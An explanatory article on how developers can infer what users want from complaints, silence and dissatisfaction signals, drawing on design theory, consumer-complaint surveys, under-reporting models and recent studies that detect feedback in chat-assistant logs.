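# Learning from user complaints and dissatisfaction

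## Why failures are easier to recognise than goals are to state

Learning from user complaints means using people's reactions to bad results to work out what they wanted, then changing the system that produced those results. Architects, software engineers and psychologists have studied parts of the problem, but most recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The approach depends on the claim that people often cannot say in advance what they want but quickly notice when they have not got it.

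Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise a forty-page report from a supplier. If someone asked her what a good summary would contain, she could say little more than that it should be short and accurate. The assistant writes a short, accurate summary with one line per chapter, and she objects within seconds because it gives a price rise no more space than the supplier's new logo. She didn't mention prices in her request, and she may not have known she cared about them until she read the summary.

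If she types her objection, she is making a complaint, which is a statement that a result was wrong, unwanted or insufficient. She might instead repeat the request, fix the summary by hand or close the window. All of these, including complaints, are dissatisfaction signals, meaning observable signs that a result failed the user. Researchers also distinguish explicit feedback, which the user intends as a judgement, from implicit feedback, where an observer has to infer the judgement. A thumbs-down or a star rating is explicit, while "Put the price rise first" is implicit because she says it to get on with her task.

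Developers already train models on human judgements, though many of these come from paid annotators and not from users in the middle of a task. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and further training turns it into an assistant. In that later stage the model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair: one chosen response, one rejected. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score *r* that predicts these choices. In the usual formulation,

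P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Finally the developer adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.) A preference pair records that A beat B. It leaves out the annotator's reason and, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out, the strength of the preference too. If the manager had compared two summaries, her choice would not have mentioned the price rise.

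### Misfits

The classic statement of the claim is Christopher Alexander's *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), a book about how architects and other designers work. In Alexander's terms, a designer makes a form that has to fit a context, as a cork has to fit a bottle. Sometimes a good fit can be defined exactly. For example, a machinist can check that a metal face is level by setting it against a standard flat block, with ink between them to mark the high spots. Most things people design for others have no such standard.

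Alexander described good fit through its failures. Nemo's Library (2009) summarises the book's model as a finite set of potential misfits, each a yes-or-no variable, with good fit occurring when every variable is zero. Part of the argument is that people notice misfits more readily than good fit, as when a man in eighteenth-century dress stands out among the other pedestrians on a modern street. Good fit "seems very largely to feed on negative instances", according to a passage reproduced in Dreamsongs' *CA Retrospective*.

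It is doubtful that anyone could write out that finite set. Essence of Software's *What is a design problem?*, which applies Alexander to software, uses the ring/silent switch of the iPhone X as its example. The gap beside the switch trapped users' hairs and yanked them out when they moved the phone away from their heads. Nobody drafting requirements for a switch would think to write "don't pull hair out", but users whose hair it pulled could recognise the fault without a list. The essay infers that complete requirements are an absurd ideal and that only trying the form in its context finds misfits reliably. It also concedes that designers know most misfits from experience, before any trial, which weakens the claim. For example, anyone who builds a ticketing app today can name scalping as a danger in advance. Goals are therefore hardest to state for new kinds of product, and for users who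 have not seen many examples.

A critical essay from Buildings and Cities objects to the word "fit". The word can mean touching at all points, as a shoe fits a foot, or being appropriate in a wider sense. Alexander's examples rely on the first meaning, which suggests that people can identify and measure misfits objectively. The objection matters for language models because a summary that says too little about the price rise is a misfit only in the wider sense. Another reader of the same report might find that summary acceptable.

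Software engineers met this problem with their clients. Traditionally, requirements had to be complete, consistent and testable before anyone built the system. But clients asked to specify a screen in advance tended to answer "I'll know it when I see it", or IKIWISI. *Requirements that Handle IKIWISI, COTS, and Rapid Change* (Boehm, 2000) describes this answer as one of the developments that unsettled the old approach. Clients who can only react to a screen need to see one early, while it is still easy to change.

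### Preferences that form during the choice

The manager may have had a criterion all along and been unable to put it into words, or she may have had none until the summary arrived. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews two decades of experiments that favour the second explanation for complex or unfamiliar choices. He argues that people form such preferences while answering, rather than reading them off a "master list", and that how the question is asked affects which preferences they form.

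His main evidence is the preference reversal. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Chance to win | Chance to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose them about equally often, but when they had to name a minimum selling price, they asked more for the $ bet about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% put a higher price on the $ bet. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding with an experiment that addressed thirteen possible artefacts, but they still found the reversals. A later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed 90% of reversals to the switch from choosing to pricing and only 10%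 to circular preferences. People pay more attention to the sums of money when they name a price, and to the odds when they choose. Reversals did disappear in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Preferences that form this way may also fade. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they reached a decision, but were back to baseline after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

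Slovic's work explains why people struggle to state goals, but it gives no reason to treat complaints as more reliable. A complaint, like a selling price, is a response to a particular situation. If the form of the question changes what gamblers prefer, then the same user may judge the same response differently when given a thumbs-down button, a five-star scale or an empty text box. Slovic does not discuss such interfaces, but this extrapolation follows closely from his account.

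### Criteria that move during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw the same thing happen with language models. They gave nine industry practitioners a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and picks automatic checks that agree with the grades. The task was to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to start grading to find out what their criteria were. The researchers called this criteria drift.

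Participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, then relaxed it to "most" after seeing how often the model broke it. Others had not considered hashtags until they saw "#Nike" in some outputs and "Nike" in others. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Several went back to change earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing that it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

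By relaxing the proper-noun rule, these users may have lowered their standard to what the model could deliver. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, a follow-up from later in 2024 with domain experts and lay users, reports similar drift and raises the question of how far participants were discovering criteria and how far they were responding to the particular outputs in front of them. Neither study settles the question. Nine people and one borrowed task are also thin evidence of how common drift is, though the newer models of 2026 give no obvious reason for human graders to have become more consistent.

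*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence. The researchers started with 4.8 million logged conversations and kept 12,000 in which later messages showed clearly what the user had hoped for and not received. The opening requests were long, averaging 366 tokens (words or pieces of words), yet users still revealed an average of 2.91 further expectations. The researchers then asked six models to predict those expectations from the opening request alone. With ten guesses allowed, the best model covered only around 40%. That figure is dated, since the test used GPT-4o and five models of seven to nine billion parameters, all far behind current systems. Every conversation also contains an unmet expectation because the researchers selected for it. Users may also have left out expectations that they could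 have stated but didn't bother to type.

### One word, several wishes

When people do state their goals, their words may not make clear what they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, a survey that asked English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents; no other value reached 25%. Most of those who requested it just wrote "factual", "accurate" or similar words. Those who elaborated wanted different things. Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group pointed to science and peer review. Others asked for facts even where these were unpopular, or told the model to reject political correctness. A model that always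 reports expert consensus would therefore please some of the people who asked for truthfulness and seem evasive to others.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, likewise sorts stated preferences into separate clusters for factual truth, honesty as a trait and admitting uncertainty. Participants in the EvalGen study also meant different things by the same criterion. All nine had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should not extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check for the hashtag character, which matched what only one of them meant.

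The PRISM answers are quick impressions, averaging 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that a respondent who asked for sources may also want to see all sides presented. Two people who independently coded a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers add that respondents probably left out qualities they already receive and take for granted, as Alexander would have predicted.

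### Where the claim breaks down

Some goals are easy to state but hard to check by eye. Anyone can ask for fewer than 100 words, but participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues did not trust themselves to judge length, which a few lines of code can check exactly. The claim that failures are easier to recognise than goals are to state holds for failures that are visible on the surface of a result, but many are not, such as factual errors in fluent prose.

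Users also need competence to notice a failure. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. The models are old and the sample is tiny, but twice a user picked the response with the most errors. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until they caught it inventing things. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda, so an objection does not guarantee that there was a failure.

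A language model that is good at producing work may still be bad at spotting faults in it. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs and then judge one another's feedback. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the sound feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the unsound feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro was excellent at writing feedback but was among those that struggled to judge it. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the task was narrow. Still, a developer who wants a model to stand in for dissatisfied users has to test how reliably it can tell bad work from good.

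Even a correct complaint from a competent user leaves most of the goal unspecified. One EvalGen participant could tell that none of the automatic checks for a criterion matched the grades, but was "lost at what would be a good implementation". Alexander's yes-or-no variables give a rough measure of how much remains unspecified. Suppose a summary can go wrong in ten independent ways. There are then 1,024 possible combinations, and only the one with no faults is good. A bare thumbs-down rules out the combination on the screen, leaving 1,023, while a complaint that names one fault rules out every combination containing it, leaving 512. Real faults are not so independent, because fixing one can cause another. Giving prices more room in a summary leaves less for delivery dates or makes the summary too long. The manager knows that the price rise deserved more than a line, but she may discover only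 when she reads the next draft whether she wants it first, at length, or together with the supplier's reasons.

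## Who complains and what silence means

The manager's objection reaches the developer only if the summary fails her, she notices, she decides that objecting is worth the effort, and some channel then records what she says. If she grumbles to a colleague instead, the developer learns nothing.

Three rates describe these steps. The failure rate is the share of results that do not serve the user's goal, whether or not the user notices. The noticing rate is the share of failures that users recognise as failures. The reporting rate is the share of noticed failures that produce a signal the developer can observe, so it covers both the decision to speak and the recording. If nobody complains about a good result,

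complaint rate = failure rate × noticing rate × reporting rate

The developer usually sees only the complaint rate. Suppose two groups use the same assistant:

| | Failure rate | Noticing rate | Reporting rate | Complaint rate | Chance of failure, given silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 10% | 80% | 25% | 2% | 8.2% |
| Group B | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 19.2% |

The assistant fails group B twice as often as group A, but group B complains half as often. A developer who assigned engineers to wherever complaints were most common would have them work on group A's problems.

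The last column shows that silence can be weak evidence of success. Out of 1,000 results for group B, 200 fail and 10 draw complaints. Of the 990 that draw no complaint, 190 (19.2%) are failures. A developer who already knew that 20% of B's results fail would barely change that estimate after hearing no complaint. Silence is good evidence of success only where most failures lead to a complaint.

### Exit, voice and doing nothing

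The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied customers of a declining firm can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. When customers leave, the firm loses money without learning what went wrong. The customers who care most about quality would make the most useful complainers, but they may leave first if they have a good alternative.

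*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) measured how often people complain, leave or do nothing. In early 1975, interviewers telephoned 2,419 people in 34 American cities about 34 kinds of product and service. Households reported a problem with about one purchase in five, excluding complaints purely about price. With price complaints included, they did nothing about 60% of the problems and complained to the seller about 31%. In another 6% of cases, their only response was to stop buying the product or dealing with the seller.

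Whether dissatisfied customers complained or left depended on the purchase. Among people who did something about a bad cosmetic, about half complained and half just stopped buying it. Among those who acted on bad home repairs, about nine in ten complained, since the house still needed repairing. A poor answer from a chat assistant seems more like the bad cosmetic, because the user can easily discard it and try another assistant.

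Complaint rates also varied with the kind of fault. Best and Andreasen separated manifest problems, such as a broken or missing item, from judgemental ones, which call for judgement, such as poor design. People had complained about 66% of the manifest problems they mentioned without prompting, and 42% of the judgemental ones. Design made up 11.6% of perceived problems but only 6.4% of voiced complaints. The manager's objection to the weight given to a price rise is a judgemental complaint, so this pattern suggests that developers hear too little about faults like the one she raised.

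People may keep quiet about judgemental faults because they expect to lose the argument. Buyers got a satisfactory result from 62% of complaints about manifest faults and 50% of those about judgemental ones. Buyers of expensive products complained about 59% of problems if they were still paying in instalments, and so could threaten to stop, against 48% if they had paid cash. *The effects of customer service on consumer complaining behavior* likewise identifies how likely dissatisfied customers think they are to succeed as the main factor in whether they seek redress or leave and criticise the seller to others.

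Richer and better-educated households complained more. For every 1,000 purchases, households in the highest of four status groups complained about 98.9 and those in the lowest about 60.7. High-status households perceived problems with 21.6% of purchases and voiced 45.8% of those problems, while low-status households perceived problems with 15.8% and voiced 38.4%. More of the gap therefore came from perceiving problems than from voicing them. Best and Andreasen thought it implausible that poorer households were buying better goods, and suggested that these households expected shoddiness and no longer saw it as a defect. Best (1981), in *When Consumers Complain*, also lists low expectations among the obstacles to perceiving a problem, and the emotional strain and financial cost of complaining among the obstacles to voicing one. But the survey did not measure the quality of the goods, so it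 cannot show whether poorer households bought fewer faulty goods or noticed fewer of the faults.

*Complaint as a Problem Solving Mechanism (1978)* criticises the survey for taking its interviewers from an activist consumer group and for probing so hard that trivial defects looked important. Respondents who said they were satisfied still had to say how the purchase could have been better, and about one in six of these answers described a problem. This probing would make people look more reluctant to complain than they are, but it does not explain the whole result, because people had complained about only 52% of the non-price problems they mentioned without the extra question.

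Comparable figures for chat assistants are poor. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models from user dissatisfaction, states that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, but it cites a 2024 blog post from a company, Nebuly, which is weak support for a general claim. Even if the figure were right, it would not be a reporting rate, because it measures the share of users willing to give feedback rather than the share of noticed failures that users report. The paper's training data give a better sense of how common silence is. Of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, 12% were labelled as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction, which leaves at least 83% with neither label. GPT-4 assigned the labels, so its mistakes affect all three figures.

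### What duplicate reports reveal

Best and Andreasen could telephone people who had not complained, but a city cannot find unreported fallen trees that way. New York's 311 service takes over three million reports a year from residents about problems such as potholes and damaged trees. If a neighbourhood sends few reports, it may have few fallen trees or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that researchers cannot tell these explanations apart if they discard duplicate reports.

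Their method uses the duplicates. When a branch falls across a pavement, several people may report it. The first report establishes that the branch is there, and the later ones show how readily people in that area report a branch once it has fallen. The model assumes that reports arrive independently at an average rate λ for as long as the problem lasts (a Poisson process). The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ. In the simplest case, the estimate for one type of incident is

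λ = reports after the first ÷ time observed after the first

where both quantities are totals over all incidents of that type. Observation stops when the city inspects or repairs the damage, or after a fixed period, which was 100 days in the main analysis.

Suppose ten branches fall in each of two districts, and the city observes each branch for five days after its first report. In one district people send 25 further reports, a rate of 25/50 = 0.5 a day per branch, so the average delay is two days. In the other they send five, a rate of 0.1 a day, so the average delay is ten days. A simple count of incidents would be ten in both districts. The method leaves out the first report because a branch enters the records only if somebody reports it, so including that report would overstate the reporting rate in every district.

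The model also gives the probability that nobody reports a branch that lies there for T days, which is e^(−λT). For ten days, this probability is under 1% in the first district and about 37% in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, they estimated an average reporting delay of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the delay was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. When they compared smaller areas, reporting in downtown Manhattan was three times as fast as in Queens. Areas with denser populations, higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported faster, but each association was modest. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population was associated with a 5.8% higher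 reporting rate. Areas with higher estimated reporting rates had slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree, so raw counts would have been a poor guide to which areas were under-reporting.

Reporting delays affected how quickly the city fixed problems. The city resolved the most dangerous tree problems within two days after they occurred in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens, and the wait for a report was similar in length to the waits for inspection and repair. The parks department could therefore reduce the inequality without changing residents' behaviour, for example by inspecting first where reports tend to come late.

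This method has two limits that matter for other systems. First, the rate λ combines noticing a problem with reporting it. City inspectors say residents have trouble finding root problems because the damage is often underground, which could explain much of the delay. Second, the method needs several independent witnesses, and Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat. Most failures of a chat assistant are private in this sense. For example, only the manager reads her summary. The method would better suit a fault that many users meet separately, such as a broken file upload, and the researchers suggest applying it to software bug reports.

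### Silence as approval and as disapproval

Silence can carry more information when someone is deliberately teaching a system. A dog trainer who gives treats for good behaviour and ignores mistakes expresses disapproval by withholding the treat. If the trainer only scolds, silence means the dog did well. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built these two meanings of silence into a learning algorithm.

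In their model a trainer judges each action and gets it wrong with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ+ after an action she considers correct and with probability μ− after one she considers incorrect. So

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

A trainer who mostly rewards might stay silent after 10% of the actions she judges correct (μ+ = 0.1) and 90% of those she judges incorrect (μ− = 0.9). If she misjudges 5% of actions, she stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones. If an action had an even chance of being correct, her silence lowers that chance to 14%. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with the two μ values swapped, silence raises it to 86%. If the two values are equal, silence doesn't change it.

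The researchers tested this with a game in which people trained a virtual dog to chase off rats. They classified trainers by how often each one responded to correct and incorrect actions. In 227 sessions with volunteers, 125 were reward-focused, so silence tended to mean disapproval. Another 93 were balanced, meaning the trainer responded to most actions of both kinds. Only six were punishment-focused, and in the other three the trainer rarely responded at all.

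Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk behaved differently from the volunteers. Across the three largest studies there, about 86% of sessions were balanced and 11% reward-focused, and the agent's appearance (dog, robot, snake or arrow) made little difference. Some volunteers came from online dog-training communities, where people favour rewards. The paid workers could earn a bonus for training the agent accurately, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. Either fact could explain the difference, but an algorithm that always interprets silence the same way would still misinterpret some trainers.

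One of the algorithms that Loftin and colleagues tested infers the trainer's feedback habits during training. Where explicit feedback has shown which action is right, the algorithm can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and incorrect actions, then use that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. In the user studies, algorithms that accounted for the trainer's strategy needed less feedback than ones that treated each response as a numerical reward.

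This probably would not work as well for chat assistants. The players watched every action and knew that their job was to teach, whereas the manager wants a summary and may close the window before reading it closely. She may also give too little explicit feedback for anyone to learn her habits. In the conversations that Wang and colleagues used, labels of dissatisfaction were more than twice as common as labels of satisfaction. Unless the assistant failed more often than it succeeded, users were more likely to comment on failures than on successes, so their silence was evidence of success. But that evidence was weak if, as in group B, users did not comment on most failures either.

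Developers sometimes assume what silence means. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions (2024)*, a language model classifies users' replies as positive or negative feedback, with a neutral option in one version. The researchers instruct the model to lean towards negative if a reply sounds neutral, but to count simply moving on to the next stage as positive. That may be reasonable in a task with clear stages, but in open conversation a user may also move on because she has given up.

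### Two corrections for missing complaints

A developer who knows how likely a failure is to draw a complaint can compensate for the missing complaints with inverse probability weighting, which counts each complaint as one divided by that probability. In group A, 20% of failures (80% × 25%) draw a complaint, so each complaint counts as five failures. In group B, 5% do, so each complaint counts as 20. For every 1,000 results, A's 20 complaints become 100 failures and B's ten become 200, which are the correct totals.

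The method fails if the probabilities are wrong. If the developer believes that 10% of B's failures draw complaints, the estimate for B falls from 200 failures to 100. Probabilities measured last year may also be out of date if a new version of the assistant makes errors that are harder to spot. And if users never notice a certain kind of failure, there are no complaints to weight.

Large weights also magnify random variation and mistaken complaints. With only ten complaints expected from group B, chance would often move the estimate by about 60 failures in either direction. If B's users also complained about five good results, the developer would infer 100 failures that never happened.

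Often the developer does not know the probabilities. Learning from positive and unlabelled data is a branch of machine learning that tries to estimate them from the same records. A "positive" is a known case of whatever the developer is looking for, in this case a result that drew a complaint. Results that drew no complaint are unlabelled, since they include both successes and failures.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave a basic result. Let g(x) be the probability that a result with features x draws a complaint, which a model can learn from the logs. Let c be the probability that a failure draws a complaint. If c is the same for every failure, then

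P(failure | x) = g(x) / c

P(failure | x, silence) = ((1 − c) / c) × (g(x) / (1 − g(x)))

For group B, g is 0.01 and c is 0.05. The second formula gives 19 × 0.0101, or 19.2%, which matches the count at the start of this section.

Elkan and Noto recommend estimating c by averaging g over the labelled cases. In a test on artificial data in which 20% of positives were labelled, this gave an estimate of 19.3%. Their derivation assumes that the features of a labelled case make it certain that the case is a positive, because only then does g(x) equal c. Complaint data may be far less informative. If the developer knows only that a result went to group B, then g is 0.01 for every result and the estimate of c is also 0.01, so the first formula implies that every result failed.

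Even a correct average for c can mislead if some users report failures more often than others. Suppose groups A and B each receive 1,000 results. A has 100 failures and 20 complaints, while B has 200 failures and 10 complaints, so c is 10% overall. Dividing each group's complaint rate by 10% gives a failure rate of 20% for A and 10% for B, when the true rates are 10% and 20%. The estimated total of 300 failures is correct, but the groups are in the wrong order. As Elkan and Noto note, dividing by a constant never changes a ranking, so this correction can't fix a ranking that uneven reporting has reversed.

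*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) calls the usual assumptions "very strong" and proposes a weaker one, under which the chance of a label can depend on recorded attributes such as a user's group. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) also builds the labelling mechanism into the learning method, because labelled cases may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive than the rest. Consumer complaints are biased in the same way, over-representing broken goods and under-representing poor design. Separate reporting rates for A and B would fix the example above, but only if the developer could learn those rates and if, within each group, the people who complained had suffered the same kinds of failure as those who stayed silent.

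Developers have to get information about those rates from something other than complaints. A survey of silent users can find problems they noticed but did not report, though not faults they never noticed. Best and Andreasen excluded such unnoticed faults from their study, giving unnecessary surgery as one example. To estimate how common these faults are, a developer would need experts to check a random sample of the results that nobody complained about.

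## Detecting dissatisfaction in conversations and behaviour

Surveys and expert checks are slow and expensive, but developers already have a log of what users typed and clicked. To learn from it, they first have to label which entries show that a result didn't meet the user's needs. If a manager reads a summary and replies "Put the price rise first", the log records her words and when she sent them, but not whether she was annoyed with the summary or happy with it and just polishing it.

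### Repeated and abandoned searches

Search engines had this problem before chat assistants did. Their developers treated a click on a result as a sign of success, but users also click on pages that turn out to be useless. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) describes a user who searched for "greenfield, mn accident", spent 36 seconds on one of the results, and then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota". The page was about an accident in 2010, but the user probably wanted one from the previous day. Only the second query suggests that the first search failed.

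The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, proposed a simple rule: if a user enters a similar query within about five minutes, the first one failed. They examined the rule on a week of search logs, counting two consecutive queries as similar if they shared a word other than very common ones. Their rough measure of success was how often the first query led to a click followed by at least 30 seconds without more searching. Compared with the average for all pairs of queries, this happened:

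| | Next query within five minutes | Next query later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries share a word | 30% less often | 40% more often |
| Queries share no word | 20% more often | 1% less often |

A similar query is therefore a sign of dissatisfaction only if it comes soon after the first. Someone who searches for "christmas crafts for kids" and later for "easy snowman christmas crafts" probably liked the first set of results.

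Even the quick version of the rule has exceptions. A user who looks up the heights of several celebrities will type "how tall is" again and again, and won't click on anything if the engine prints each height above the results. Every search would count as failed by these measures, even though the user got every answer. Hassan and colleagues then used finer measures of similarity, and found that a model based only on queries predicted satisfaction better than models based on clicks, and that a model using both did best.

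Some users neither click nor search again. Search companies used to count this as failure too, until Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) pointed out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that the results page may already have answered the question. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate and leave. The researchers called this good abandonment. To estimate how common it was, they sampled 3,600 Google queries from the United States, Japan and China that users had not followed with a click or another query within 24 hours. They judged from each query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The share of sampled queries judged "yes" or "maybe" ranged from 19% for Japanese searches on computers to 55% for American searches on phones.

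These figures are upper bounds, because the actual page was often worse than the ideal one. From the real results, the researchers judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of these cases on computers and 70% on phones. They could not ask the users, so even these lower figures depend on guesses about what people wanted.

A chat assistant always shows its answer on the page, so a user leaving without replying is even harder to interpret than an abandoned search. Most research on chat looks at what users write next.

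### Five kinds of feedback in chat

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' replies into five categories, four negative and one positive. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations that had more than one exchange and removed those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations, with 101 instances in total. The examples below show what the manager might write in each category.

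| Category | Example | Instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Summarise the report, with most of the space for costs" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted the price rise first" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "When does the price rise start?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you, that's great" | 9 |

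Most of these are implicit feedback, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues call them explicit because the evidence is in the user's words. A correction gives the developer the most useful information. A rephrased request is easy to miss because it looks new unless the reader compares it with the previous one. Asking for clarification is the mildest of the negative categories, since it implies that the answer was broadly right but incomplete.

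A follow-up question is also the most debatable sign of dissatisfaction. If a manager reads an assistant's summary and asks when the price rise starts, the summary may have omitted something she needed, or it may have made her curious. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) cites follow-up questions as a possible sign of satisfaction because they can show curiosity. One dataset could therefore count her question as a complaint while another counts it as approval.

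A million conversations are too many to annotate by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five definitions to a language model, Mixtral, and asked it to find and classify the feedback. On the conversations they had already annotated, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human annotations. Its precision, the share of marked passages that were correct, was 43%, and its recall, the share of the 101 real instances that it found, was about 58%. It put only 38 of the 58 matches in the right category. The researchers argue that many of the errors are debatable. For example, after the assistant had explained how it worked, a user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral marked this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

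Across the whole collection, Mixtral marked 173,859 instances of feedback, with about 15 negative ones for each positive one. A developer who knows the precision and recall can correct the total:

real instances = marked instances × precision ÷ recall

If the error rates from the small sample held throughout, there were about 130,000 real instances, and Mixtral found roughly 75,000 of them. The correction gives a better count but doesn't identify which passages were marked wrongly, so a model trained on the marked passages would learn from the wrong ones too.

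### Rubrics learned from thumbs

Categories written by researchers may not suit every product. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, developed a method called SPUR that derives its criteria from conversations in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each conversation along with its thumb label and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
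2. GPT-4 condenses these lists, a batch at a time, into a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction and another of ten signs of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each sign is present. If it is, GPT-4 rates its likely effect on the user's overall satisfaction from 1 to 10.

The final score is the total for signs of satisfaction minus the total for signs of dissatisfaction. Suppose a user thanks the assistant (rated 7 by GPT-4), complains about its tone (5) and corrects a fact (4). The conversation scores 7 − 9 = −2. The developer can see which signs produced that number, which is harder with a model that outputs only a verdict. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) pursue the same aim in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*. Their later method, PRAISE, also classifies satisfaction by criteria written in ordinary language.

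Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on chats from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, using about 400 labelled conversations to build the rubrics. They measured accuracy with F1, a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. SPUR scored 75.4%, against 68.3% for GPT-4 without rubrics and 73.3% for a simple statistical model, so the rubrics improved accuracy modestly. A reward model of the kind used in RLHF scored 52.7%. The researchers attribute the low score to its training data, which did not come from the users in the conversations.

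The rubrics did not transfer well between products. On three other sets of conversations, the Copilot rubrics were less accurate than rubrics learned from those conversations, which raised F1 by 13% on average. Inaccurate information was a larger source of dissatisfaction with Copilot, while users of a booking assistant more often had to search for options themselves or accept one they liked less.

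Thumbs also give a skewed picture of what users think. Lin and colleagues trained lightweight classifiers to recognise two of SPUR's signs, gratitude and negative feedback, and ran them on a week of live conversations. Users expressed approval more through thumbs and disapproval more in words. Rubrics derived from people who click thumbs may therefore miss some of the ways other people complain.

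SPUR also produced the labels in WildFeedback, a dataset for training models (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The conversations come from WildChat, a collection of over a million chats from people who shared their logs in return for free access to GPT models. Wang and colleagues used WildFeedback, in which 12% of conversations are labelled as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. The label changed from dissatisfied to satisfied after the assistant revised its answer in only 491 of the 88,920 conversations. Either few revisions worked, or few users said so when a revision did work.

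The users never confirmed GPT-4's labels, but researchers can check such labels against careful human readers or against the users themselves.

### Comparison with human readers

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, made the first kind of comparison. They took 75 of the LMSYS conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had annotated, added 34 random ones from WildChat, and labelled every user message after the first. Two of the three researchers both labelled about half of the conversations, working independently. Their agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact category.

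They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label the same messages. It detected feedback with 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. An earlier prompt had higher precision (76%) but lower recall (27%). On an easier test, in which the model was given one exchange and the user's reply to it, recall was 69.2%. Precision was 100%, but every reply in that test contained feedback, so false positives were impossible.

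GPT-4o-mini was no better than chance at telling which messages contained feedback. Its precision was 61.1%, but by the researchers' counts, 271 of the 327 user messages after the opening requests (83%) contained feedback, so marking those messages at random would have given a precision of about 83%. Even with opening requests included, 63% of the 433 messages contained feedback.

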